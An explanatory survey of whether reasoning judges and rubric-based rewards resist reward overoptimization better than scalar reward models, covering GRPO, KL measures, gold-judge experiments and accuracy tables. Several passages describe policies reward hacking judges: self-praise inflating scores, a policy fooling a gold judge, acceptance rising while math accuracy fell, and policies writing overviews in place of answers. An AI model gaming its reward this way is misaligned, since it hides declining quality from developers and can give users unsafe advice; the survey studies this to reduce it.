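# Do reasoning judges and rubric-based rewards resist overoptimization better than scalar reward models?

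## Reward models, judges and how overoptimization is measured

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers use reward models late in training, after the language model has learned to predict the next word from a large body of text. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the policy can gain reward through the reward model's errors and omissions instead of through better responses, which is called exploitation or reward hacking. Overoptimization is training the policy past the point where a higher reward still means higher quality.

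The classic reward model returns a single number. Newer ones are language models that may reason in text before scoring a response, or may grade it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Researchers disagree about whether the newer kinds resist overoptimization better, partly because they measure it differently.

### Tasks without an answer key

For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the last line of a math solution with the known answer or by running code against tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers give a clear pass or fail but depend on problems with accessible answers. Such a program can't check whether an essay is persuasive or whether medical advice is complete for the person who asked.

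*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing text as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the transition appends that token. Only the reward is unknown, so developers have to reconstruct it from data about human behavior or preferences. Tasks with no known reward are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of its customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

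### Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person sees several responses to one prompt and says which is better. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers then took a language model, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and response. A reward model built this way is called a scalar reward model, and it generates no text.

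Training needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one. If responses $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the response the person chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points higher and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the model orders wrongly.

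This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no probability and the zero point is arbitrary. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted the choices of the rest about 70% of the time. The reward model therefore mispredicts roughly three in ten of the held-out labelers' comparisons before the policy is optimized against it.

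### One response, four kinds of reward model

Suppose a user says her father takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. The policy answers, warmly and fluently, that ibuprofen works well for joint pain and that he should take it with food and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. The answer omits the most important fact, that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The scores that follow are illustrative.

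A scalar reward model might give a response 1.4, on a scale where the average response gets 0. We can't tell from the score whether it reflects the response's tone, its tip about food or its sensible ending.

A judge is a language model used as a reward model, and it gives its verdict as text or as token probabilities. An answer-only judge gives its verdict immediately. When grading from 0 to 9, it might assign probability 0.2 to 8, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 6. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns such probabilities into a finer reward by taking the expected grade, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, which is 6.9 in this example. A judge that makes a yes-or-no decision is called a verifier. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) computes a reward by subtracting the verifier's raw score for the token "No" from its raw score for "Yes"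 and mapping the difference to the range from 0 to 1.

A reasoning judge writes text first, then gives a verdict that depends on that text, the prompt and the response. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) defines its "thinking" judges this way. Such a judge might write that the right answer depends on a drug interaction and that the response never mentions bleeding, then give a grade of 2. It might instead write that the response is clear, practical and refers the user to a doctor, then give a 7. Writing first lets the judge reason before the verdict, but doesn't guarantee that it reasons about the right thing.

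A rubric-graded judge receives weighted criteria along with the prompt. For this question, the criteria might be that the response warns about bleeding (weight 5), suggests a safer painkiller or a call to the pharmacist (weight 3), and says when to see a doctor (weight 2). The judge marks only the last as met, so the weighted reward is 2 out of 10. The reward depends heavily on which criteria the rubric's writer includes. Without the bleeding item, the same response would have earned 2 out of 5. Rubrics and reasoning can be used together or separately. For example, the judges Liu and colleagues test include an answer-only judge, which applies a rubric without writing out its reasons.

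### From scores to a changed policy

Many of the experiments on judges use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt: 64 in the original work, eight in the experiments of both Liu and colleagues and Wang. The reward model scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for response $i$,

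$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage while lowering the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go.

If a judge scores four responses 3, 5, 5 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Now suppose the worst response ends with a paragraph of self-praise, which leads the judge to score it 9 instead of 3. The mean rises to 6.5 and the standard deviation to 1.66. The worst response now gets an advantage of +1.51, while the best drops to +0.30 and the two middling ones to −0.90. This one scoring error changes the training signal for the whole group. It also trains the policy to produce self-praise more often, so the next group will probably contain more of it.

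Dividing by the standard deviation can make a judge's preference in the first decimal place affect the policy as strongly as a large difference in quality. For example, scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 give exactly the same advantages as 3, 5, 5 and 7. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for questions that the policy answers correctly almost every time or almost never. Implementations differ slightly. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size when it computes the standard deviation, as the example above does, while dividing by one less would give ±1.22 instead of ±1.41.

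To say how much optimization has taken place, researchers usually report how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ the trained one, $x$ the prompt and $y$ a response. It is the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of how much more likely each has become on a log scale. Imagine a policy with only two possible responses, which at first gives the rarer one 10% of the time. If training raises that share to 50%, the divergence is 0.51 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). At 90% it is 1.76. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero.

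Developers often subtract a multiple of this log ratio from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. InstructGPT's developers did so expressly to limit overoptimization. Liu and colleagues and Wang both train without this penalty, so their reward doesn't limit how far the policy can move to raise the judge's score.

### The gold-judge design

Measuring overoptimization directly is expensive because people would have to rate responses repeatedly throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, an approach later work has copied. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained scalar reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then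 optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score under the gold model, which it never trained on.

They applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model keeps the highest-scoring one. For best-of-$n$ the divergence follows from a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a choice among 1,000 responses amounts to about 5.9 nats. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

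$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In both, the first term makes the gold score climb and the second eventually drags it down. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, and is back at its starting level by 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Meanwhile the small model's own score keeps rising. The authors chose the best-of-$n$ form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then held in a test with $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small movements.

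Noise partly explains why the gold score rises and then falls. If the small model's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by only half a point for each point gained in the small model's score. This slows the rise but cannot by itself make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, but the gold score still fell.

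Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found much the same shape with openly available models, then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

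Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the square root in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by treating each possible response as a draw from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy within $K$ nats of its start can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set a second limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of those exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, ignoring how many of them are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by a factor of only about 1.4, and once a policy has moved much further than $\log M$ nats, its reward model can't guide the extra movement. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters,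 the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variance.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, and a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their runs, a KL penalty also raised the gold score no more than early stopping would have, though they suspected this result was sensitive to the training settings.

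### What a gold judge can and cannot show

The design used for scalar reward models also applies to judges. Liu and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. They train smaller judges on its grades and use each one as a training judge, whose scores the policy learns to raise. They then use gpt-oss-120b to grade the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Raychev and colleagues train their own 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the higher-voted story in each pair as the better one.

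The comparison between training judges is fair because the same gold judge supplies the labels for all of them and the final evaluation. If a training judge's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting places where the training judge fails to reproduce the gold judge. Detecting this exploitation requires no human labor.

The gold judge is still a model, and it can make some of the same errors as the training judge. Let $Q$ be the quality of a response as a careful expert would see it, $B$ an error that both judges make, and $E$ an error that only the training judge makes. The training judge's score is then $Q + B + E$ and the gold score is $Q + B$, so the difference between them is $E$. This gap widens when a policy exploits $E$, but exploiting $B$ raises both scores and looks like an improvement. If both judges in the warfarin case reward a warm, confident tone and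 fail to notice when a response omits drug interactions, training will make the advice warmer but no safer, and the gold score will rise without a downturn.

$B$ is likely to be sizable. The training judge learns from the gold judge's labels, so it picks up the gold judge's biases along with its competence. Using judges from the same model family can increase $B$ further. Liu and colleagues avoided a Qwen3 gold judge because their training judges were Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues use Qwen3 throughout. Their gold judge is also answer-only, like one of the two kinds of judge they compare, and they acknowledge that this similarity could account for part of any answer-only advantage. Their gold judge matched 79% of the vote-based labels on held-out stories, but people wrote those stories, so the result is weak evidence of how well it judges stories that a policy writes after hundreds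 of steps of training against a judge.

Gao and colleagues identified the mismatch between gold labels and what people want as a second source of overoptimization, which their setup could not capture. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. In later experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies fooled a gold judge.

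One remedy is to test judges on problems that have an answer key and hide the key from the judge. Wang trains small policies on grade-school math problems against judges that see only the problem and the proposed solution. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82 out of 1 to a solution that correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these to 31 instead of 41. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang calls this exploitation rather than overoptimization because accuracy never rose first, as it does in overoptimization as Gao and colleagues use the term. Some correct answers were also marked wrong. In a check of 300 accepted answers that had been marked wrong, 5.7% were errors by the program that extracts the final number. Arithmetic is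 also very different from essays or medical advice, where the only references are people and other models.

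## The case that a judge which reasons before scoring is harder to exploit

Checking a response takes computation, because the judge has to redo sums, compare the text with the instructions and recall facts. A scalar reward model must do all of this in one pass through its network. Where one pass isn't enough, the model relies on surface features associated with good responses in its training data, such as length, a confident tone or a tidy layout. A judge that writes before scoring can test a response's claims one by one. For example, if it adds 5, 8 and 28 in writing and gets 41, it has a reason to reject a solution that gives 31. The judge's score should then depend less on surface features, which leaves a policy fewer easy ways to raise it.

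Some theory supports the claim about a single pass. Language models are transformers, networks that send text through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision, if it answers at once, can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Such circuits can't tell whether a long string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. If the model first writes $T$ intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can solve, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds more.

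These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out that a large scalar model can check one paragraph. They also matter less when a response includes its intermediate steps, since a network can compare every step with the one before it in parallel. Some checks, such as noticing that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, are mostly recall and need hardly any sequential computation. The theory therefore supports reasoning judges more strongly for math than for medical advice or essays.

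### Learning to write out the check

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares verifiers that write out a check with discriminative verifiers, which output a decision directly. In one example, a man subscribes to two services that cost $10 each, less 20% for buying them together. The solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the verifier that wrote out its check recalculated the price and gave 0.0015. In another example, the solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. The discriminative verifier gave it 0.84, and the other verifier gave it 0.25. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the mechanism, so the examples don't show how often it operates.

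Their verifier writes a check $v$ of solution $y$ to problem $x$, and its score is the probability it then gives to the word "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct:

$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v).$$

Such a verifier learns by imitating written checks, which the researchers generated with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Keeping only the checks that reached the right verdict wasn't enough, because a guess is right half the time. So they showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote each check, then left that solution out of the verifier's training data.

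The verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, chose among candidate solutions to high-school competition problems. With about five candidates to choose from, it did as well as the discriminative verifier did with 32. A version that gave only a verdict, with no written check, did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so most of the gain came from the written check and not from answering with a word instead of a number. Part of the gain may come from averaging 32 checks per solution. Choosing the best of 32 is a mild form of optimization, about 2.5 nats by the formula for best-of-$n$, and the chosen solutions were graded against an answer key, so the gain is in correct answers. This is better evidence than accuracy on isolated solutions, though Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

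In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to preferences. They had an 8-billion-parameter judge write its reasoning about pairs of responses, then trained it on the reasoning that had led to the labeled winner. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 67.4%, no better than before training. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make reasoning that led to correct verdicts more probable relative to reasoning that led to wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as that of a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula.

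The reasoning judge's advantage appeared on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained on pairs about math, code and logic, the scalar model reached about 94% accuracy on similar held-out pairs and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On the reasoning prompts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the scalar model did worse than chance, while an answer-only judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. This matters for overoptimization because a policy in training also moves toward unfamiliar responses, which Gao and colleagues considered the main reason gold scores fall. But nobody had optimized the RewardBench responses against these judges, and Mahan and colleagues listed reward hacking as a question for later research.

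### J1: turning preferences into a checkable task

By 2025, developers were training judges with reinforcement learning, but open-ended prompts have no answer key for checking a verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, solved this by building response pairs where they knew the better response in advance. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response to the original instruction. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for four, the worse response might be a well-written recipe with chicken. For 5,000 competition math problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer.

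The judge reads the prompt and both responses, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that led to correct verdicts, with no example reasoning to imitate. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses, usually in about 500 tokens. Because the worse response is often fluent, the judge can't earn much by favoring fluent responses. However, the judge mostly learns from the WildChat pairs to notice departures from the instruction, and following the instruction is only one part of quality.

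Judges that compare two responses often favor one position, whichever response is in it. The Meta team therefore put both orders of every pair into the same training batch. A judge that always picks the first response would still be right half the time, so the team also tried giving a reward of 1 only if the judge is right in both orders, which such a judge never is. On a test set of right and wrong answers, this stricter reward raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 39% to 44%. The share of verdicts that flipped with the order fell from 37% to 29%.

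A third variant scores one response at a time, from 0 to 10. It is trained on the same pairs and receives a reward of 1 when it scores the better response higher. Scoring responses separately keeps their order from affecting the result, but the 8-billion-parameter version gave both responses the same score in 9% of pairs.

The order of two responses has nothing to do with their quality, so swapping them directly tests whether written reasoning frees a judge from surface features. Reasoning did so only partly, since even the 70-billion-parameter judge, which was trained on both orders, reversed 22% of its verdicts after the swap.

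### Borrowed reasoning and self-taught reasoning

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a judge to imitate reasoning written by other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for just under 9,000 pairs of responses and reached the wrong verdict on about a quarter of them, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote the reasoning for those cases after seeing the right answer. The judge then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Under its instructions, the judge classifies each prompt as reasoning or chat. For reasoning prompts, it solves the problem itself, then checks the responses against its solution. For chat prompts, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it.

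One example in the RM-R1 paper compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained with reinforcement learning alone chose the longer list for being organized and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected that list for including skin lesions and vision loss, which it judged atypical. The first judge also wrote out its reasons but still relied on surface features. RM-R1's objection to vision loss is doubtful, because the disease can damage the retina. Without outside sources, a judge can check a claim only against what it learned in training.

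*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips the imitation stage. It starts with models that already reason at length, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trains them with the same +1 and −1 reward on about 420,000 pairs. The starting model may matter, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a similar recipe failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which led its developers to switch to a related model that reasons before responding. But the larger J1 judge was trained successfully from the same Llama model, so other parts of the recipe must matter too.

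### How much accuracy reasoning adds

The most informative comparisons are between an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge trained from the same base model on the same pairs. The numbers below are static accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that match the reference labels on a fixed set of responses.

| Comparison | Test set | Answer-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, 8B | RewardBench, all prompts | 78.9 | 81.9 |
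| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | RewardBench, reasoning prompts | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | RewardBench, hard chat prompts | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | PandaLM, human preferences | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32B | RewardBench, all prompts | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32B | RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32B | RMB, helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.9 | 73.0 |

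Reasoning raised the score in six of the seven rows, with the largest gain on prompts that call for reasoning. It lowered the score by four points on hard chat prompts. In the RM-R1 rows, the judges also differ in how they were trained. The answer-only judge learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judge's training ended with reinforcement learning.

RM-Bench tests the claim about surface features most directly, since it checks whether a reward model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scores 95.1% on RewardBench but only 70.9% on RM-Bench. The best RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, scores 90.9% on RewardBench and 83.9% on RM-Bench. One would expect this if scalar models depended more on style. The RM-R1 judge's lead on RM-Bench comes largely from math (92%) and code (74%).

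J1's results show a similar split. On pairs with a right and a wrong answer, training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge from 65.7% to 72.9%, compared with 66.7% for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from DeepSeek. On pairs that people had voted on, the judge rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, below the scalar model's 68.3%. In a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, Liu and colleagues likewise find that judges that write text usually beat discriminative ones built on the same base model in some reasoning scenarios. The evidence for an advantage on open-ended tasks is much weaker.

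Newer judges have improved mainly at small sizes. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge that lists the differences between two responses, marks which ones matter, and builds its rubric from those. It scores 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, an average of 81.1%. The seven other judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters in the comparison average between 72% and 78%, below the 79% of ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. On RM-Bench's chat prompts, RIGHTDIFF scores 73.1%, ArmoRM 67.8%, and two small RM-R1 judges 64.0% and 66.6%.

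The comparison leaves out the large judges of 2025, which remain ahead. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge averages 87.4% on the same two test sets, and the larger J1 judge averages 88.0%. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that averages 81.3% in the RM-R1 results, although overlap with its training data may have inflated that number. A small judge that reasons is therefore not reliably more accurate than a small scalar model.

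### From accurate verdicts to fewer exploits

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't show how well it resists exploitation, because a policy in training can shift toward responses the judge gets wrong. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time is easy to exploit if the policy can learn to produce the kinds of responses it misjudges. Showing that better checking leads to fewer exploits therefore requires evidence from policy training.

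The way these judges are trained also gives a reason to doubt that they are harder to exploit. Training rewards J1, RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models only for their verdicts, not for the reasoning that precedes them. While preparing data for RM-R1, Chen and colleagues found that about 30% of a popular preference dataset came from a source whose rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. They removed these pairs. If they had kept them, a reasoning judge could have earned full reward on them by spotting the marker and writing a plausible justification, just as a scalar model could have learned to give low scores to responses with the marker.

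RIGHTDIFF's developers argue that this happens with length and formatting too, and they change the reward to prevent it. A second model compares the differences and criteria that the judge names with a list of reference evidence, and the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{align}}$ is the matched share of the reference evidence. A correct verdict that finds two of four reference points earns 0.5. Only as many claims count as there are reference points, so a judge can't gain by listing everything. The fix concedes that reasoning alone doesn't keep a judge away from cheap features.

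Some evidence from policy training favors reasoning judges. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on questions without reference answers. The policy wrote eight responses per question, the 32-billion-parameter judge compared each with four others, and the reward was a chess-style rating computed from wins and losses. Accuracy on two exams with answer keys, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, rose steadily during training, so the policy was learning more than how to score well with the judge. But the experiment had no scalar or answer-only judge for comparison, so it can't show that the reasoning was responsible. In a separate test, DPO on the judge's labels raised a policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 using labels from GPT-4o. The judge labeled a fixed set of responses once in that test, so the policy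 had no chance to adapt to the judge's errors.

Raychev and colleagues made the missing comparison between reasoning and answer-only judges, using creative writing. Reinforcement learning trained reasoning judges far better than earlier methods did. It raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, compared with 64.7% for imitating a larger model's reasoning and 60.7% for training on the judge's own successful reasoning. Reasoning judges trained this way were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, even though stories have no answer key. But when the same judges were used to train policies, the gold judge usually gave higher ratings to the policies trained with answer-only judges.

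## The case for grading against explicit rubrics

Without a rubric, a reasoning judge still has to choose its own criteria. In the warfarin case, one judge might check for drug interactions while another rewards clarity. A rubric sets the criteria in advance, such as whether the response warns about bleeding. Advocates expect this to reduce the influence of a judge's general biases. They add that people can read and correct the criteria, and that a small judge may be able to apply them.

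*CARE* (2026) calls rubric rewards "harder-to-game" than scalar ones. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) also criticize reasoning judges trained on preference labels. Such a judge writes out reasons, but its standards remain hidden in its weights, so they expect it to be about as brittle as a scalar model on unfamiliar responses.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion $k$ in a rubric has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for things a response should do and negative for faults. The judge sets $g_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ holds for the response and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

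$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A response therefore earns credit for each good thing it does and each fault it avoids, and the reward runs from 0 to 1. Here is the ibuprofen answer again, with a negative criterion added to the earlier three.

| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about serious bleeding | 5 | No | 0 |
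| Suggests a safer painkiller or a call to the pharmacist | 3 | No | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Tells the user that her father can take ibuprofen | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The reward is 2/14, or 0.14, and the answer's warmth does not raise it. A blank response would score 4/14 for avoiding the fault, which seems right, since no answer is safer than this advice. If the policy adds a sentence about bleeding but still recommends ibuprofen, the reward rises to 7/14. The sum treats the criteria as independent, even where failing one should make the whole answer fail.

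Developers could instead subtract 4 points when the fault appears. That would lower every response's total by the same amount, and because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the policy would learn the same thing.

### Narrower questions and editable criteria

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) gives hand-picked examples of how criteria change a judge's scores. For a prompt requesting a Spanish translation of a greeting, a 72-billion-parameter judge without criteria gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With two criteria, that the text is in Spanish and that it translates the greeting accurately, the same judge gave them 95 and 0. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, also distinguished the two. But it gave 33 and 8 to two acceptable sentences containing the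 word "dense", while the judge with criteria gave both about 97.

Judges can be biased even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges favored their own outputs on a coding test with objective criteria. In the worst case, GPT-5 was up to 20 times more likely to overrate its own work than that of unrelated models.

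Once developers notice a fault in a rubric, they can correct it by editing the text. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added one criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. To fix the same fault in a scalar model, developers would usually have to collect new comparisons and retrain it. Jia and colleagues revised the general guidelines from which their judge writes its criteria. This raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 85.4% to 90.7% without training the judge.

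### Checklists against scalar reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter model read several responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail and turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then graded two responses per instruction, scoring each item 25 times from 0 to 100 and averaging the scores. When code could check an item exactly, such as a required keyword, the researchers averaged the program's result into the item's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to prefer the higher-scoring response.

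The baselines included two scalar reward models and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response satisfies the constraints in an instruction, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare models' responses to general requests.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
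| Skywork, scalar, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, scalar, 8B | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist policy improved on all four of these and on a fifth test, IFEval, which checks formatting instructions. The last two rows are the clearest evidence for rubrics, because they use the same judge and differ only in the checklist. The comparison with scalar models is mixed. Skywork's policy beat the checklist policy on both tests of general requests, by almost nine points on AlpacaEval. The checklist policy's clear wins came on tests that also break an instruction into requirements, so these tests partly reward it for learning their form.

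This experiment couldn't reveal overoptimization because the judge graded a fixed set of responses once and DPO made only two passes over them. But the overviews from the early experiments show that a policy could still learn an exploit.

Jia and colleagues replaced a scalar reward model with a rubric-guided judge of 235 billion parameters, keeping the starting policy and training data fixed. They used online reinforcement learning, where the judge scores new responses throughout training. When the judge scored one response at a time, the average over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 69.4. All of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, and the average of the other four fell slightly. A version that compared responses in pairs reached 71.3. The judge's size may explain some of the improvement, and scores after training don't show when either policy peaked.

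### Reference answers and smaller judges

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to GRPO in medicine and science. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 prompts, using reference answers as a guide. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over four hours. Its rubric gives the judge medical details it would otherwise have to know. The highest-weighted criteria are applying the dose formula, which yields 780 units, and recommending only about 150 at first. A lower-weighted criterion covers the reason for starting low, which is that rapid overcorrection is dangerous.

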